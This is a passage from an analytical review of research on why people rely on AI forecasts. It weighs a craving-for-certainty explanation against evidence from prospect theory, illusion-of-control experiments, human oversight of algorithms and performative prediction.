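It probably matters more whether people can use the information. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero note that in earlier studies of tests for diseases and infections, typically only 10% to 30% of people refused. In Malawi, about 20% of adults at risk of HIV chose not to learn their test results, even when researchers offered them money to find out. The comparison is rough, because the people in those studies differed from the German public in many ways, but it suggests that people are much more interested in bad news they can act on. Unlike a craving for certainty, the performance explanation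 predicts this.

Uncertainty can be very stressful, yet few people want to get rid of it. One possible explanation is that not knowing something bothers people only when they are thinking about it. The participants in the shock experiment could hardly forget a shock that might be seconds away, but most people can go for weeks without wondering when they will die. This fits Giddens's idea that routine keeps such questions out of mind.

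The regret theory, however, predicts that people want to know less as an event comes closer, because the possible answers start to matter more. If so, the man waiting for his scan result should be putting off the phone call rather than pressing a chatbot for an answer. Both kinds of patient surely exist, but the shock experiment can't show which reaction is more common because it gave participants no choice about whether to find out.

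*Uncertainty about paternity* reports that most men in two countries would also prefer not to know whether they are the biological father of their child. It describes this choice as learning "to live with uncertainty". Nowotny recommends something close to this, and many people apparently do it already when the subject is painful enough.

### A certain loss or a gamble

*It's Not the AI* (Steffen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) goes further than Nowotny. It says that people often prefer "a certain negative outcome to facing uncertainty", and argues that AI exploits this weakness by giving confident answers that soothe anxiety, even when those answers are guesses. Moshe Vardi, whose point about friction Nowotny borrowed, is one of the paper's four authors.

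They attribute the claim to Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and support it with his earlier research with Amos Tversky, but that research found nearly the opposite. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, a theory of how people choose between risky options, Kahneman and Tversky gave 95 people a hypothetical choice between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000.

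Figures that Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992 help to explain why people choose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 pounds over a certain loss of 3,000. Each extra pound lost hurts a little less than the one before, so losing 4,000 feels about 1.29 times as bad as losing 3,000, rather than 1.33 times. People also treat an 80% chance of a loss as if it were about 67%. Multiplying 0.67 by 1.29 gives 0.86, so the gamble feels about 14% less bad than the certain loss. If people gave the 80% its full weight, the result would be 1.03 and the gamble would feel slightly worse. The certainty of the loss is therefore a large part of what they are trying to avoid.

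The preference reverses when a large loss is very unlikely. In the same 1979 paper, 83% of 72 people would rather lose 5 pounds for certain than face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000. People who buy insurance make this kind of choice, but they get protection from the loss, which a forecast of an unavoidable misfortune does not provide.

Steffen and colleagues also cite loss aversion, status quo bias and ambiguity aversion. Loss aversion means losing a sum hurts people more than gaining the same sum pleases them, and status quo bias means people tend to keep what they have. Neither implies that people prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain one.

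Ambiguity aversion is more relevant. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. They don't know which colour they will draw from either urn, so their preference is for known odds rather than certainty.

This explains the appeal of risk scores better than a craving for certainty does. A patient who learns that her risk is 14% still doesn't know whether she will fall ill, but she now has stated odds instead of unknown ones, and many people would find that a comfort. That explanation doesn't support Nowotny's claim that people forget they are looking at probabilities, since the probabilities would be what they wanted.

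Steffen and colleagues cite a book of interviews, which three of them edited, for the specific idea that a craving for certainty promotes blind trust in AI. Interviews can suggest such a motive, but they can't show how much it contributes to trust. Steffen and colleagues also name a competing motive first, the love of convenience, which belongs to the performance explanation.

### Good news and bad news from an invented forecast

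Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, tested how readily people believe forecasts about themselves that have no basis. They asked 238 people for the date, time and place of their birth, gave them a short personality test, and had them invest a virtual $10,000 over ten rounds of a game. Each person then read three forecasts of their future as an investor, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had prepared the forecasts in advance, and nothing the participants did affected them.

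The three texts opened differently but contained the same prediction. Half the participants read that they made rational decisions and their investments would do better than average. The other half read that they were impulsive and their investments would do worse. Everyone then rated the forecasts on a seven-point scale.

Women with a bachelor's degree who got good news, the reference group in the statistical analysis, rated the AI forecast 5.10 for validity (how convincing and accurate it seemed). Ratings for astrology were 0.66 points lower, while those for personality psychology were about the same as for AI. People who believed one source tended to believe the others. A rating one point higher for astrology went with a rating 0.31 points higher for AI, after the researchers allowed for age, education, attitudes to AI and other traits. People with stronger paranormal beliefs also found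 the AI forecast more valid, as did people more interested in their own future as investors.

None of the participants had seen the AI get anything right, so a record of good performance can't explain their belief, and they didn't have to justify it to anyone. But the link between astrology and AI is weaker evidence of superstition than it appears, because the same people rated nearly identical texts one after another. Anyone who thought "rational investor" was a good description had reason to give all three a high score, and some people give high ratings to everything.

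Bad news lowered validity ratings by 1.19 points, whatever the source. For the reference group, that would bring the AI forecast's rating down to about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) reports that people also found favorable forecasts more personal, reliable and useful.

This is a problem for the idea that people believe forecasts because they want certainty. The good and bad forecasts were equally definite, so someone who mainly wanted the question settled should have believed both equally. Participants seem to have believed what they liked hearing, or what matched their opinion of themselves. The second reason can be sensible, since a person who has just invested cautiously for ten rounds has evidence against a forecast that she is impulsive.

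The experiment doesn't refute Nowotny's claim about relief, because nobody asked participants how they felt or whether they would rather not have had the forecast. A person might also doubt bad news at first and feel relieved once they are sure of it. But a forecast can't relieve anyone's uncertainty until they believe it, and these participants were slower to believe bad forecasts. If people generally react this way, relief at bad forecasts should be less common than Nowotny suggests, at least when the forecasts come from an algorithm people have no strong reason to trust.

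Lee and colleagues suggest that people may turn to AI as they turn to astrology, for guidance in uncertain and anxious times. They did not measure how uncertain or anxious their participants were, and every forecast was definite. It would have been useful to include a forecast such as "you have a 60% chance of doing better than average". If people who disliked uncertainty found this much less convincing than the definite version, that would be some direct evidence that a wish to remove uncertainty is the motive.

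### Losing control and looking for order

Compensatory control theory, which Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed in 2008, offers a more precise account of why anxious times might drive people towards forecasts. According to the theory, people need to see the world as orderly. When they feel they have lost control over their own lives, they compensate by believing more strongly in something outside themselves that keeps order, such as a god or a government. In one of the original experiments, people who had recalled an event they couldn't control expressed more belief in a controlling God than people who had recalled one they could.

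An algorithm could play a similar role. Someone who has just lost his job might find comfort in a careers tool that seems to capture how the labour market works. He would want order rather than a definite answer, so an explicit estimate of "60%" might satisfy him as well as a "yes". Like Nowotny's account, the theory therefore implies that trust should rise when life becomes unpredictable, but it doesn't assume that people mistake a probability for a fact.

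The evidence for the theory has weakened since 2008. In 2018, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment on belief in God in the United States and the Netherlands. Reminding people of their lack of control did not increase their belief. Real losses of control, such as illness or unemployment, may have effects that a few minutes of writing about an old memory can't reproduce. Still, the theory is too uncertain to support much of the argument about AI.

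### Refusals and need for closure

The most direct test so far used need for closure. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers from an AI system. Half of the answers were true and half false. The system answered every question for some participants and refused to answer two or four for others.

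People were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals. They rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, but still preferred a false answer to a refusal.

A simpler explanation for this than a craving for certainty is that an answer that may be right is more useful than "I'm unable to answer that question". The average accuracy ratings imply that false answers scored about 3.1 out of 5, so people must have thought many of them could be right. When the system refused only twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5, although the questions still went unanswered.

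The gap in satisfaction between answers and refusals was about the same for people with a high need for closure (1.93 points) as for people with a low one (1.96). If people disliked refusals because they wanted closure, the gap should have been larger for those with a high need for it.

Need for closure did matter in other ways. Participants also judged the system as a whole, including how competent and trustworthy it was and whether they would use it again. People with a high need for closure rated systems that sometimes refused to answer 0.41 points lower than the system that always answered, while people with an average or low need rated both kinds of system about the same. Those with a high need were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated the true answers 0.72 points more accurate than the false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need.

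These results support a modest version of Nowotny's claim. People who more strongly want definite answers seem to prefer a system that always provides them and to be a little less critical of its answers. Need for closure may not be the cause, because people who score high on it could differ in other ways, such as how much they know about health or law. Nahar and colleagues also measured opinions rather than reliance, so a person who disliked the cautious system might still have followed its advice.

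*Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school students, found less sign that personality matters. Most of the students trusted chatbots a good deal whatever their psychological traits, and they mainly used them for schoolwork. One said that if he or she was unsure about a question and chose B, but the chatbot said D, "I'll definitely believe it". This is trust in a source that the student thinks is competent, as the performance explanation predicts. Uncertainty is part of it too, because the student defers when unsure, but deferring to a better-informed source at such moments is sensible and needs no craving. (When nearly everyone's trust is high, it is also hard to detect any effect of personality.)

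### When the future is hard to predict

Dietvorst and Bharti's *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* reports, from nine studies with 4,820 participants, that people are less willing to use algorithms where outcomes are harder to predict. This also counts against the idea that people trust algorithms because they crave certainty. The paper explains the finding by "diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error", meaning that the first unit of error bothers people a lot and each further unit bothers them less.

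Suppose an algorithm's temperature forecast is always off by 4 degrees, while a friend's guess is exactly right half the time and off by 9 degrees the other half. The friend is the worse forecaster, with an average error of 4.5 degrees. But if the annoyance an error causes equals the square root of the error in degrees, the algorithm causes an annoyance of 2 every time, while the friend causes 0 or 3, which averages 1.5. A person who felt this way would ask the friend.

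In a more predictable place, the algorithm might be only 1 degree out, and the friend's advantage would disappear. Choosing the friend resembles gambling on a loss of 4,000 pounds rather than accepting a certain loss of 3,000. In both cases, people reject a reliably somewhat bad result for a chance of avoiding it.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, argues more generally that people care more about being right than about keeping their average error small. A defender of Nowotny could say that wanting to be exactly right is itself a desire for certainty. But in these experiments, that desire led people to choose human judgement over algorithms, even though human judgement was often worse. Similarly, *Blame the Machine?* cites an experiment in which 130 business students, asked to forecast share prices, thought the same forecast less accurate when they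 believed it came from an algorithm.

*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, however, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity to error in a representative survey about how many errors people would accept from algorithms. The two results may not conflict, because the survey asked about acceptable error rates, whereas Dietvorst and Bharti had people choose between forecasters.

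People could also respond differently to chatbots. When a statistical model is visibly a few degrees off every day, users can't hope for a perfect answer from it. A chatbot, like a friend, gives a single definite answer that might be exactly right, and the user often never learns how far off it was. People who reject a formula for predicting their career might therefore accept a chatbot's opinion on the same question, though these experiments can't show whether they do.

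### Planning a life with ChatGPT

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, observed 14 people, aged from 20 to over 80, as each made a long-term plan with ChatGPT and talked about it in a session of around two hours. The plans included losing weight, learning to make films, getting along better with a girlfriend and taking a 14-day trip to Japan.

ChatGPT relieved some of the participants' uncertainty. One participant managing anxiety said that splitting big goals into small tasks gave "a sense of control", and another felt confident "because it's guiding me". But ChatGPT also created uncertainty. It planned daytime activities for a traveller who was arriving at night, and one participant complained that it made up citations. The participant managing anxiety also found that plans with too much detail made the anxiety worse, which suggests that people don't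 always want the future settled.

Participants rarely thought the plans showed what would happen. They treated most as outlines to adapt, and some participants checked the facts elsewhere. Of the 89 prompts that Wang and Liu sorted by purpose, 15 asked for factual information or for ChatGPT to justify what it had said. One participant asked it whether it had reliable sources or had "guessed at some answers". Another said ChatGPT would be more believable with fewer compliments. As a group, participants wanted answers that mentioned uncertainty and the possibility of failure.

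When participants compared ChatGPT with other ways of planning, they talked about effort and privacy. They said that searching online was "messy and overwhelming", that planning by hand took a lot of time and "brain energy", and that a friend might pass on a secret. Someone comfortable with uncertainty about the future could use a chatbot for the same reasons.

Fourteen people can't represent everyone who uses ChatGPT. Most of them used it several times a day, so they had probably learned about its faults. The interviewers also explained uncertainty and asked about it directly, which may have made participants more critical than they would be when using ChatGPT alone. Even so, participants asked for more discussion of how their plans might fail, which people who wanted certainty above all would be unlikely to do.

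### A smaller claim

The wish to remove uncertainty is real, but the evidence that it drives reliance on AI is weak. Uncertainty is stressful when people can't avoid thinking about it, and people with a high need for closure judge cautious systems more harshly. But most people in the surveys did not want to know for certain about future misfortunes, participants found bad forecasts less believable than good ones, and people chose algorithms less often when outcomes were harder to predict. If everyone strongly wanted certainty, each of these three results would have been the opposite.

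The evidence better supports the narrower claim that some people accept a definite answer too easily when they face a question they can't put out of their minds. The man waiting for his scan result may be one of them, but he is a poor model for someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, or for a caseworker with 40 fraud flags to clear by Friday.

The performance explanation accounts better for ordinary use, but it can't explain why people believed an invented forecast from an AI they had never seen working. The institutional explanation hardly applies to these studies, because the participants had nobody to answer to. Their belief shows that people can trust a forecast without pressure from an organisation, but the studies don't measure how much such pressure would add.

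Researchers could test the motive more directly by adding a forecaster to the shock experiment. Before each trial, participants could pay a few pence for an AI's prediction, which would not help them avoid the shock. All of them would be told that the AI is right 60% of the time. Half would see predictions worded as "there will be a shock", and the other half would see "there is a 60% chance of a shock". Someone who buys only useful information should pay for neither. If people paid most when they felt most unsure, and paid more for the flat statement than for the percentage, a wish to remove uncertainty would be the best explanation.

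## Whether prediction gives people control or takes it away

A forecast of a shock that nobody can prevent may calm people, but it gives them no control over the shock. They would have an illusion of control only if they felt they could now influence whether it came.

Nowotny's paradox goes further than this illusion, because it implies that people who use AI to control the future lose some of their control by acting as the AI predicts. That is a claim about what happens to people rather than what they believe, so the paradox and the illusion need separate evidence.

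### Lottery tickets

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported six experiments on games of chance and argued that people often act as if they could influence luck. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the best known of them. Office workers could buy a $1 lottery ticket, a card with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven picked their own card, while 26 others took the one the experimenter gave them. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. On average, people who had picked their card wanted $8.67, and the others wanted $1.96.

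In another experiment, some people learned the three numbers on their lottery ticket one at a time over several days, while others saw all three on the day they bought it. Langer then let everyone swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% turned down the better odds and kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

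Langer thought that people treat a game of chance as a game of skill when it includes choice, personal involvement, competition or familiarity. Chatbots offer plenty of choice and involvement. A man might spend an evening rewriting his question about the job market and picking the answer he likes best, without gaining any more influence over whether he finds a job.

But people may refuse to part with a lottery ticket even if they don't think it is likely to win. Bar-Hillel and Neter offered students a small payment to swap one lottery ticket for another, and fewer than half agreed, compared with over 90% when the students had pens instead. The researchers ruled out several explanations, including that students overrated their own ticket's chances. They concluded that students wanted to avoid the regret they would feel if a ticket they had given away won.

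Other researchers have struggled to repeat Langer's result. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who failed to replicate it in four experiments. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 more experiments with 10,825 participants, registering their plans in advance. In the first, people either picked three numbers from one to six or got three at random, and won if a computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, those who had picked their numbers rated their chances at 5.49, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In a later experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a single number, and both groups bet 21 cents on average.

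In some of the last experiments, choice seemed to affect people's beliefs, but only because people with a hunch acted on it. The researchers hid a prize in one of several boxes, and a minority of people thought the box they had chosen was more likely to contain it. When the researchers also asked for ratings before the choice, they found that these people had favoured that box from the start. People who got a box at random usually didn't get the one they had a hunch about, so they were less likely to favour it.

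Clark and Wohl accept this finding but think much of Langer's idea still holds. Someone who plays family birthdays already believes those numbers are special before buying a ticket, which is still a mistake about chance. Mistaken beliefs about control are also more common among people with gambling problems, whom Klusowski and colleagues did not set out to recruit. So illusions of control exist, but finding that people value a choice doesn't show that choosing makes them feel more in control.

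Clark and Wohl also discuss secondary control, which is closer to Nowotny's subject. Psychologists say people use primary control when they change their surroundings and secondary control when they make sense of events they can't change. A gambler who takes a losing streak as a sign that a win is due has a false sense of secondary control, and someone reading a forecast could have one too. A false sense of control can even be comforting. In one experiment, patients with panic disorder breathed air with added carbon dioxide, which can bring on panic. Those who believed they could reduce the gas with a dial panicked less, although the dial did nothing.

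No participants in these studies received a forecast, so the studies can't show that a risk score has the same effect as a lottery ticket or a dial. Research on algorithms has mostly studied how much control people feel they have over the algorithm itself.

### Settings that do nothing

In some lifts, the "close door" button has no effect on the door. Langer told CNN in *Illusion of control* that such buttons "do have a psychological effect".

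In *The illusion of control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues looked for a similar effect on social media, where an algorithm chooses which posts people see. Participants were more satisfied with an experimental feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting was random. On real platforms, though, settings had little effect on satisfaction, and people often just scrolled quickly to find what they wanted.

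The effect was much smaller when three of the same researchers helped test it again. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) gave 762 people 60 seconds with a Twitter feed. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that only shuffled them, and others had no slider. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with about one point in the 2018 study. Only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%.

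Hsu and colleagues suggest that part of the original effect may not have been a placebo effect. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so even the fake slider brought up new ones. In the 2025 experiment, people could keep scrolling through posts without using the slider.

On this evidence, a useless setting makes few people feel in control. But a minute with a Twitter feed is a weak test, because hardly anything depends on it. People who spend months adjusting a system they care about might become more attached to its settings or find out that the settings don't work.

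### Slight adjustments

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use a statistical model when they had even a little control over its forecasts. Participants forecast how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use the model's forecasts instead of their own, and they knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

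A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Two percentiles is a small adjustment to a model that is typically wrong by 17.5. Even someone who always adjusted in the right direction could reduce the average error only to about 15.5. People also didn't use their whole allowance, and those with a limit of two percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.33 on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the forecasts without minding how much.

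Participants knew the limit on their adjustments, and in the first experiment they had to type it out, so this may not be an illusion of control, although it looks like one. People who could adjust the forecasts were more likely to rely on the model, so their forecasts were more accurate and they earned more money. In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model was better than they were.

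The same small concession would be harmful if the model were worse than the people using it. If a company added an "adjust" button to a bad hiring tool, its managers might accept the tool more readily even though they had almost no power to correct it.

### Overseers who approve

Governments often require a person to check an algorithm's output. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses the Act's explicit mention of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output.

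Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, because they miss the algorithm's errors and overrule it in the wrong cases. The policies then create a "false sense of security". Agencies adopt flawed tools because a person is supposed to catch the mistakes, and that person gets the blame for missing them. The illusion of control here belongs mainly to lawmakers and the public, and an official who approves 40 cases in a morning may not share it.

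Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested human oversight of AI with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. One group got advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, a second got advice from a system that used both and strongly favoured men, and the rest got no advice. The researchers warned the second group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as often as the first group followed the fair system's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

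The participants may have been doing the job as they understood it. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, not on fairness, and the discriminatory models were more accurate in the researchers' checks (about 91% compared with 85%). In interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI, whose errors they couldn't correct without knowing what counted as an error.

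People monitoring an algorithm can also be less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, according to research by Sele and Chugunova cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

The best-known counterexample comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that a fault had made the county's software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had the details of the call and the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

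It is hard to know which result is typical. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. Even an excellent overseer may give no control to the person the decision affects. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that this person needs room to "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. A borrower could lose control because of a prediction she never sees, even if the bank's staff all feel in charge of it.

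### Prophecies that fulfil themselves

Robert Merton, Nowotny's teacher, explained in 1948 how a prediction based on a false belief can come true because people act on it. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In his example, a sound bank fails because a rumour that it is insolvent makes customers rush to withdraw their money. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof, which begins what Merton called "a reign of error". He also described the opposite, a prophecy that fails because people act on it.

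Later sociologists studied such effects under the name "performativity". The word comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that someone who says "I promise" is making a promise, not describing one. Donald MacKenzie, who also identified the certainty trough, applied the idea to finance in his book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). In 1973 economists published a formula for pricing options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. At first, prices on Chicago's new options exchange did not match the formula well. Traders began to carry sheets of prices calculated from it, and over the following years market prices moved closer to those it produced. The match worsened after the 1987 stock market crash.

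MacKenzie argues that traders helped make the formula accurate by using it. But trading also became cheaper and easier in those years, which made the market more like the one the formula assumed, so it is hard to say how much their sheets contributed.

Merton's bank customers acted on a false belief, whereas the traders only had to find the formula useful. Nowotny describes something closer to Merton's case in *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, where she writes that "by believing their predictions, we begin to change our behaviour". A prediction can also change someone's future without that person believing it or knowing it exists.

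### A loan model that raises defaults

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out the mathematics of such effects. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. To see what happens over time, suppose that *p* is the predicted risk and the share of borrowers who actually default is 0.10 + 0.4*p*. (The figures are invented.)

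Suppose a bank adds nothing to its interest rate for risk, and 10% of borrowers default. It trains a model on these borrowers, predicts a 10% risk and raises its rate accordingly. At the higher rate, 14% default, so the bank retrains the model on the new data and raises the rate again.

| Round | Predicted default | Actual default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 16.2% |
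| 4 | 16.2% | 16.5% |
| After many rounds | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The process settles where the prediction equals the result, at *p* = 0.10 + 0.4*p*, which gives *p* = 0.10 / 0.6, or 16.7%. The model now looks perfectly calibrated, but 167 of every 1,000 borrowers default instead of 100. The bank's use of the model caused the extra 67 defaults, which are four in ten of those the model correctly predicts.

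Perdomo and colleagues call a model like this performatively stable. It best fits the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes such a model's predictions as calibrated "not to past data but to the outcomes they induce".

In symbols, let θ be the model's settings, D(θ) the distribution of cases that results from using the model with those settings, and ℓ(*Z*; θ) its error on a case *Z*. The settings θ* are performatively stable if

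θ* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* is drawn from D(θ*).

E is the average, and "arg min" means the value of θ that makes the average error smallest. θ* appears on both sides because the model has to be the best fit to data it helped produce.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and a small change to the model has only a limited effect on outcomes. Retraining converges in the loan example because the 0.4 is less than one. If it were one or more, each rise in the prediction would raise defaults by at least as much, and the prediction would climb until the bank expected everyone to default.

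A stable model need not be a good one. The loan model has a Brier score of 0.139 at the stable point, where lower is better. If the bank had predicted no risk at all, 10% of borrowers would have defaulted and the score would have been 0.10. A plainly wrong prediction would have been more accurate by this measure and left fewer people in default. (The bank might still prefer the calibrated model if the extra interest more than covered its losses.)

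Rewarding a model for accuracy alone can also make people more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias moves towards the prediction. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the prediction is 50%, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. The stable prediction is 75%, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But the average squared error is lowest if the model predicts 83%, because the coin then lands heads 77% of the time and is easier to predict. Similarly, if a shop rewarded its recommendation system only for predicting purchases correctly, the system might push customers into habits without anyone intending it. This is close to what Nowotny fears.

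Checking a model's calibration won't reveal such effects. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo's framework doesn't consider the case in which nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of introducing one. To measure that effect, the bank could lend to some randomly chosen borrowers at the ordinary rate and compare the share who defaulted with the share among the other borrowers.

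### A warning that lowers the risk

Now suppose a prediction of illness makes people take more care, so that a predicted risk of *p* leads to a share of 0.30 − 0.5*p* falling ill. Without a warning, 30% would fall ill. When doctors warn people of a 30% risk, only 15% do. If the doctors then retrain the model and warn of a 15% risk, people take less care and 22.5% fall ill. With repeated retraining, the share rises and falls by smaller amounts each time and settles at 0.30 / 1.5, or 20%.

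The model is perfectly calibrated at 20% and prevents ten cases of illness per hundred people. The original warning prevented 15, but it looked badly wrong because it stated a risk of 30% and only 15% of people fell ill. A health service that cared only about calibration would replace the original warning with the less effective model.

Doctors should say what the number refers to rather than exaggerate the risk, because people would probably stop listening once they noticed the exaggeration. "Your risk is 30% if you change nothing" can be true even if most people change something. But such a statement becomes harder to check as the warning succeeds, because fewer people carry on as before.

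Nowotny's paradox doesn't apply to patients who make a prediction fail in this way.

### Rain does not respond to forecasts

Weather forecasts can give people control without changing the weather. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, carrying an umbrella for a day is as bad as losing £2, and getting soaked is as bad as losing £10. Without a forecast, it is best to carry the umbrella every day, which costs £2 a day, because never carrying it would cost an average of £3 a day.

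A calibrated forecast now gives a 90% chance of rain on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest. For someone who takes the umbrella only on the 90% days, the average daily cost is 50p for carrying it and 75p for sometimes getting soaked. The total falls from £2 to £1.25, although each day's weather is still uncertain and nobody can influence the rain.

Forecasts can also save lives. Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine estimated in 2023 that making temperature forecasts in the United States 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year, because people could prepare better for heat and cold. A temperature forecast doesn't change the temperature, but a forecast of the number of deaths might lead people to take precautions that make it wrong.

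### When the paradox holds

A prediction takes control away from someone in the way Nowotny describes only if three conditions hold. Somebody who can affect the outcome must act on the prediction, the action must push the outcome towards what was predicted, and the person who loses control must lose more from this than they gain from knowing what is likely. This is a paradox only if that person used the prediction to gain control. Otherwise, one party is using a prediction to another's disadvantage, which is a common conflict of interest.

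| Prediction and response | Effect on the outcome | Who gains control | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain is likely, so a walker takes an umbrella | None | The walker | Nobody |
| A patient's heart risk is high, so she takes a tablet | Away from the prediction | The patient | Nobody |
| A borrower may default, so the bank charges more | Towards the prediction | The bank, if the interest covers its losses | The borrower |
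| A student asks an AI tutor if he can pass maths, hears that he probably can't, and stops studying | Towards the prediction | Nobody | The student |

Only the student's case meets every condition. He asked for the forecast so he could plan, and his response to it made failure more likely. A 70% chance of failing might be enough to make him give up, even if he didn't mistake the forecast for a certainty.

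### How large the effects are

The 0.4 and 0.5 in the loan and illness examples are invented, and researchers have few field measurements to replace them with. One large effect comes from the dating site OkCupid, which around 2014 showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of their real scores. According to Hsu and colleagues, people who thought they were a good match were almost twice as likely to start and keep up contact as people who thought they were a bad one. But sending a message takes little effort, and the result doesn't show whether the couples were happy together.

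In a 2019 laboratory experiment, Bradley Turnwald and colleagues gave people randomly chosen genetic test results. Those told they had a gene for poor exercise capacity then had less endurance on a treadmill, whichever version of the gene they really had. This is good evidence that a prediction about someone's body can be self-fulfilling, at least in the short term.

Longer-term effects on everyday habits seem to be much smaller. In 2016 Gareth Hollands and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of people who had learned their genetic risk of a disease. The news had little or no effect on whether they smoked, what they ate or how much they exercised. If people generally adapted their lives to forecasts, as Nowotny suggests, there should have been larger changes in one direction or the other. (Taking a tablet is easier than giving up smoking, so heart-risk scores may have more effect on prescriptions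 than on habits.)

Institutions can also predict an outcome without changing it much. Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied a system that schools in Wisconsin had used for nearly a decade to identify students at risk of dropping out. They reported in 2023 that the system ranked students' risk accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

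Defendants who got longer sentences because of Virginia's sentencing scores lost control over their future, even though the scores had no detectable effect on reoffending.

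## Whether reliance grows into dependence

People can ask a chatbot what to do 20 times a day, far more often than a defendant gets a risk score. Some critics fear that this habit ends in dependence. They argue that confident answers relieve people of uncertainty, so people come to trust the answers blindly and eventually can't decide without them. To test this, researchers have to track the same people's use of AI over months or years.

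### Asking to be told

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied personal questions that have no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a job. They say people use a chatbot as an "oracle" when they ask it to settle such a question rather than help them think it through.

| Task | "Tell me" | "Help me think" |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Why do I keep procrastinating? | What are common reasons for procrastinating? |
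| Judging what is right | Was my manager unfair to me? | What might make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choosing what to do | What should my fitness goals be? | What are some ways to set fitness goals? |
| Writing | Write a text saying I can't come | Make my email shorter |

These categories measure what people hand over to a chatbot, not what they believe about it. Someone who asks it to write a text cancelling dinner doesn't think it is all-knowing. People also ask their friends whether a manager was unfair, and may ignore the answer. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the categories describe how people phrase their questions and can't show what they do with the answers.

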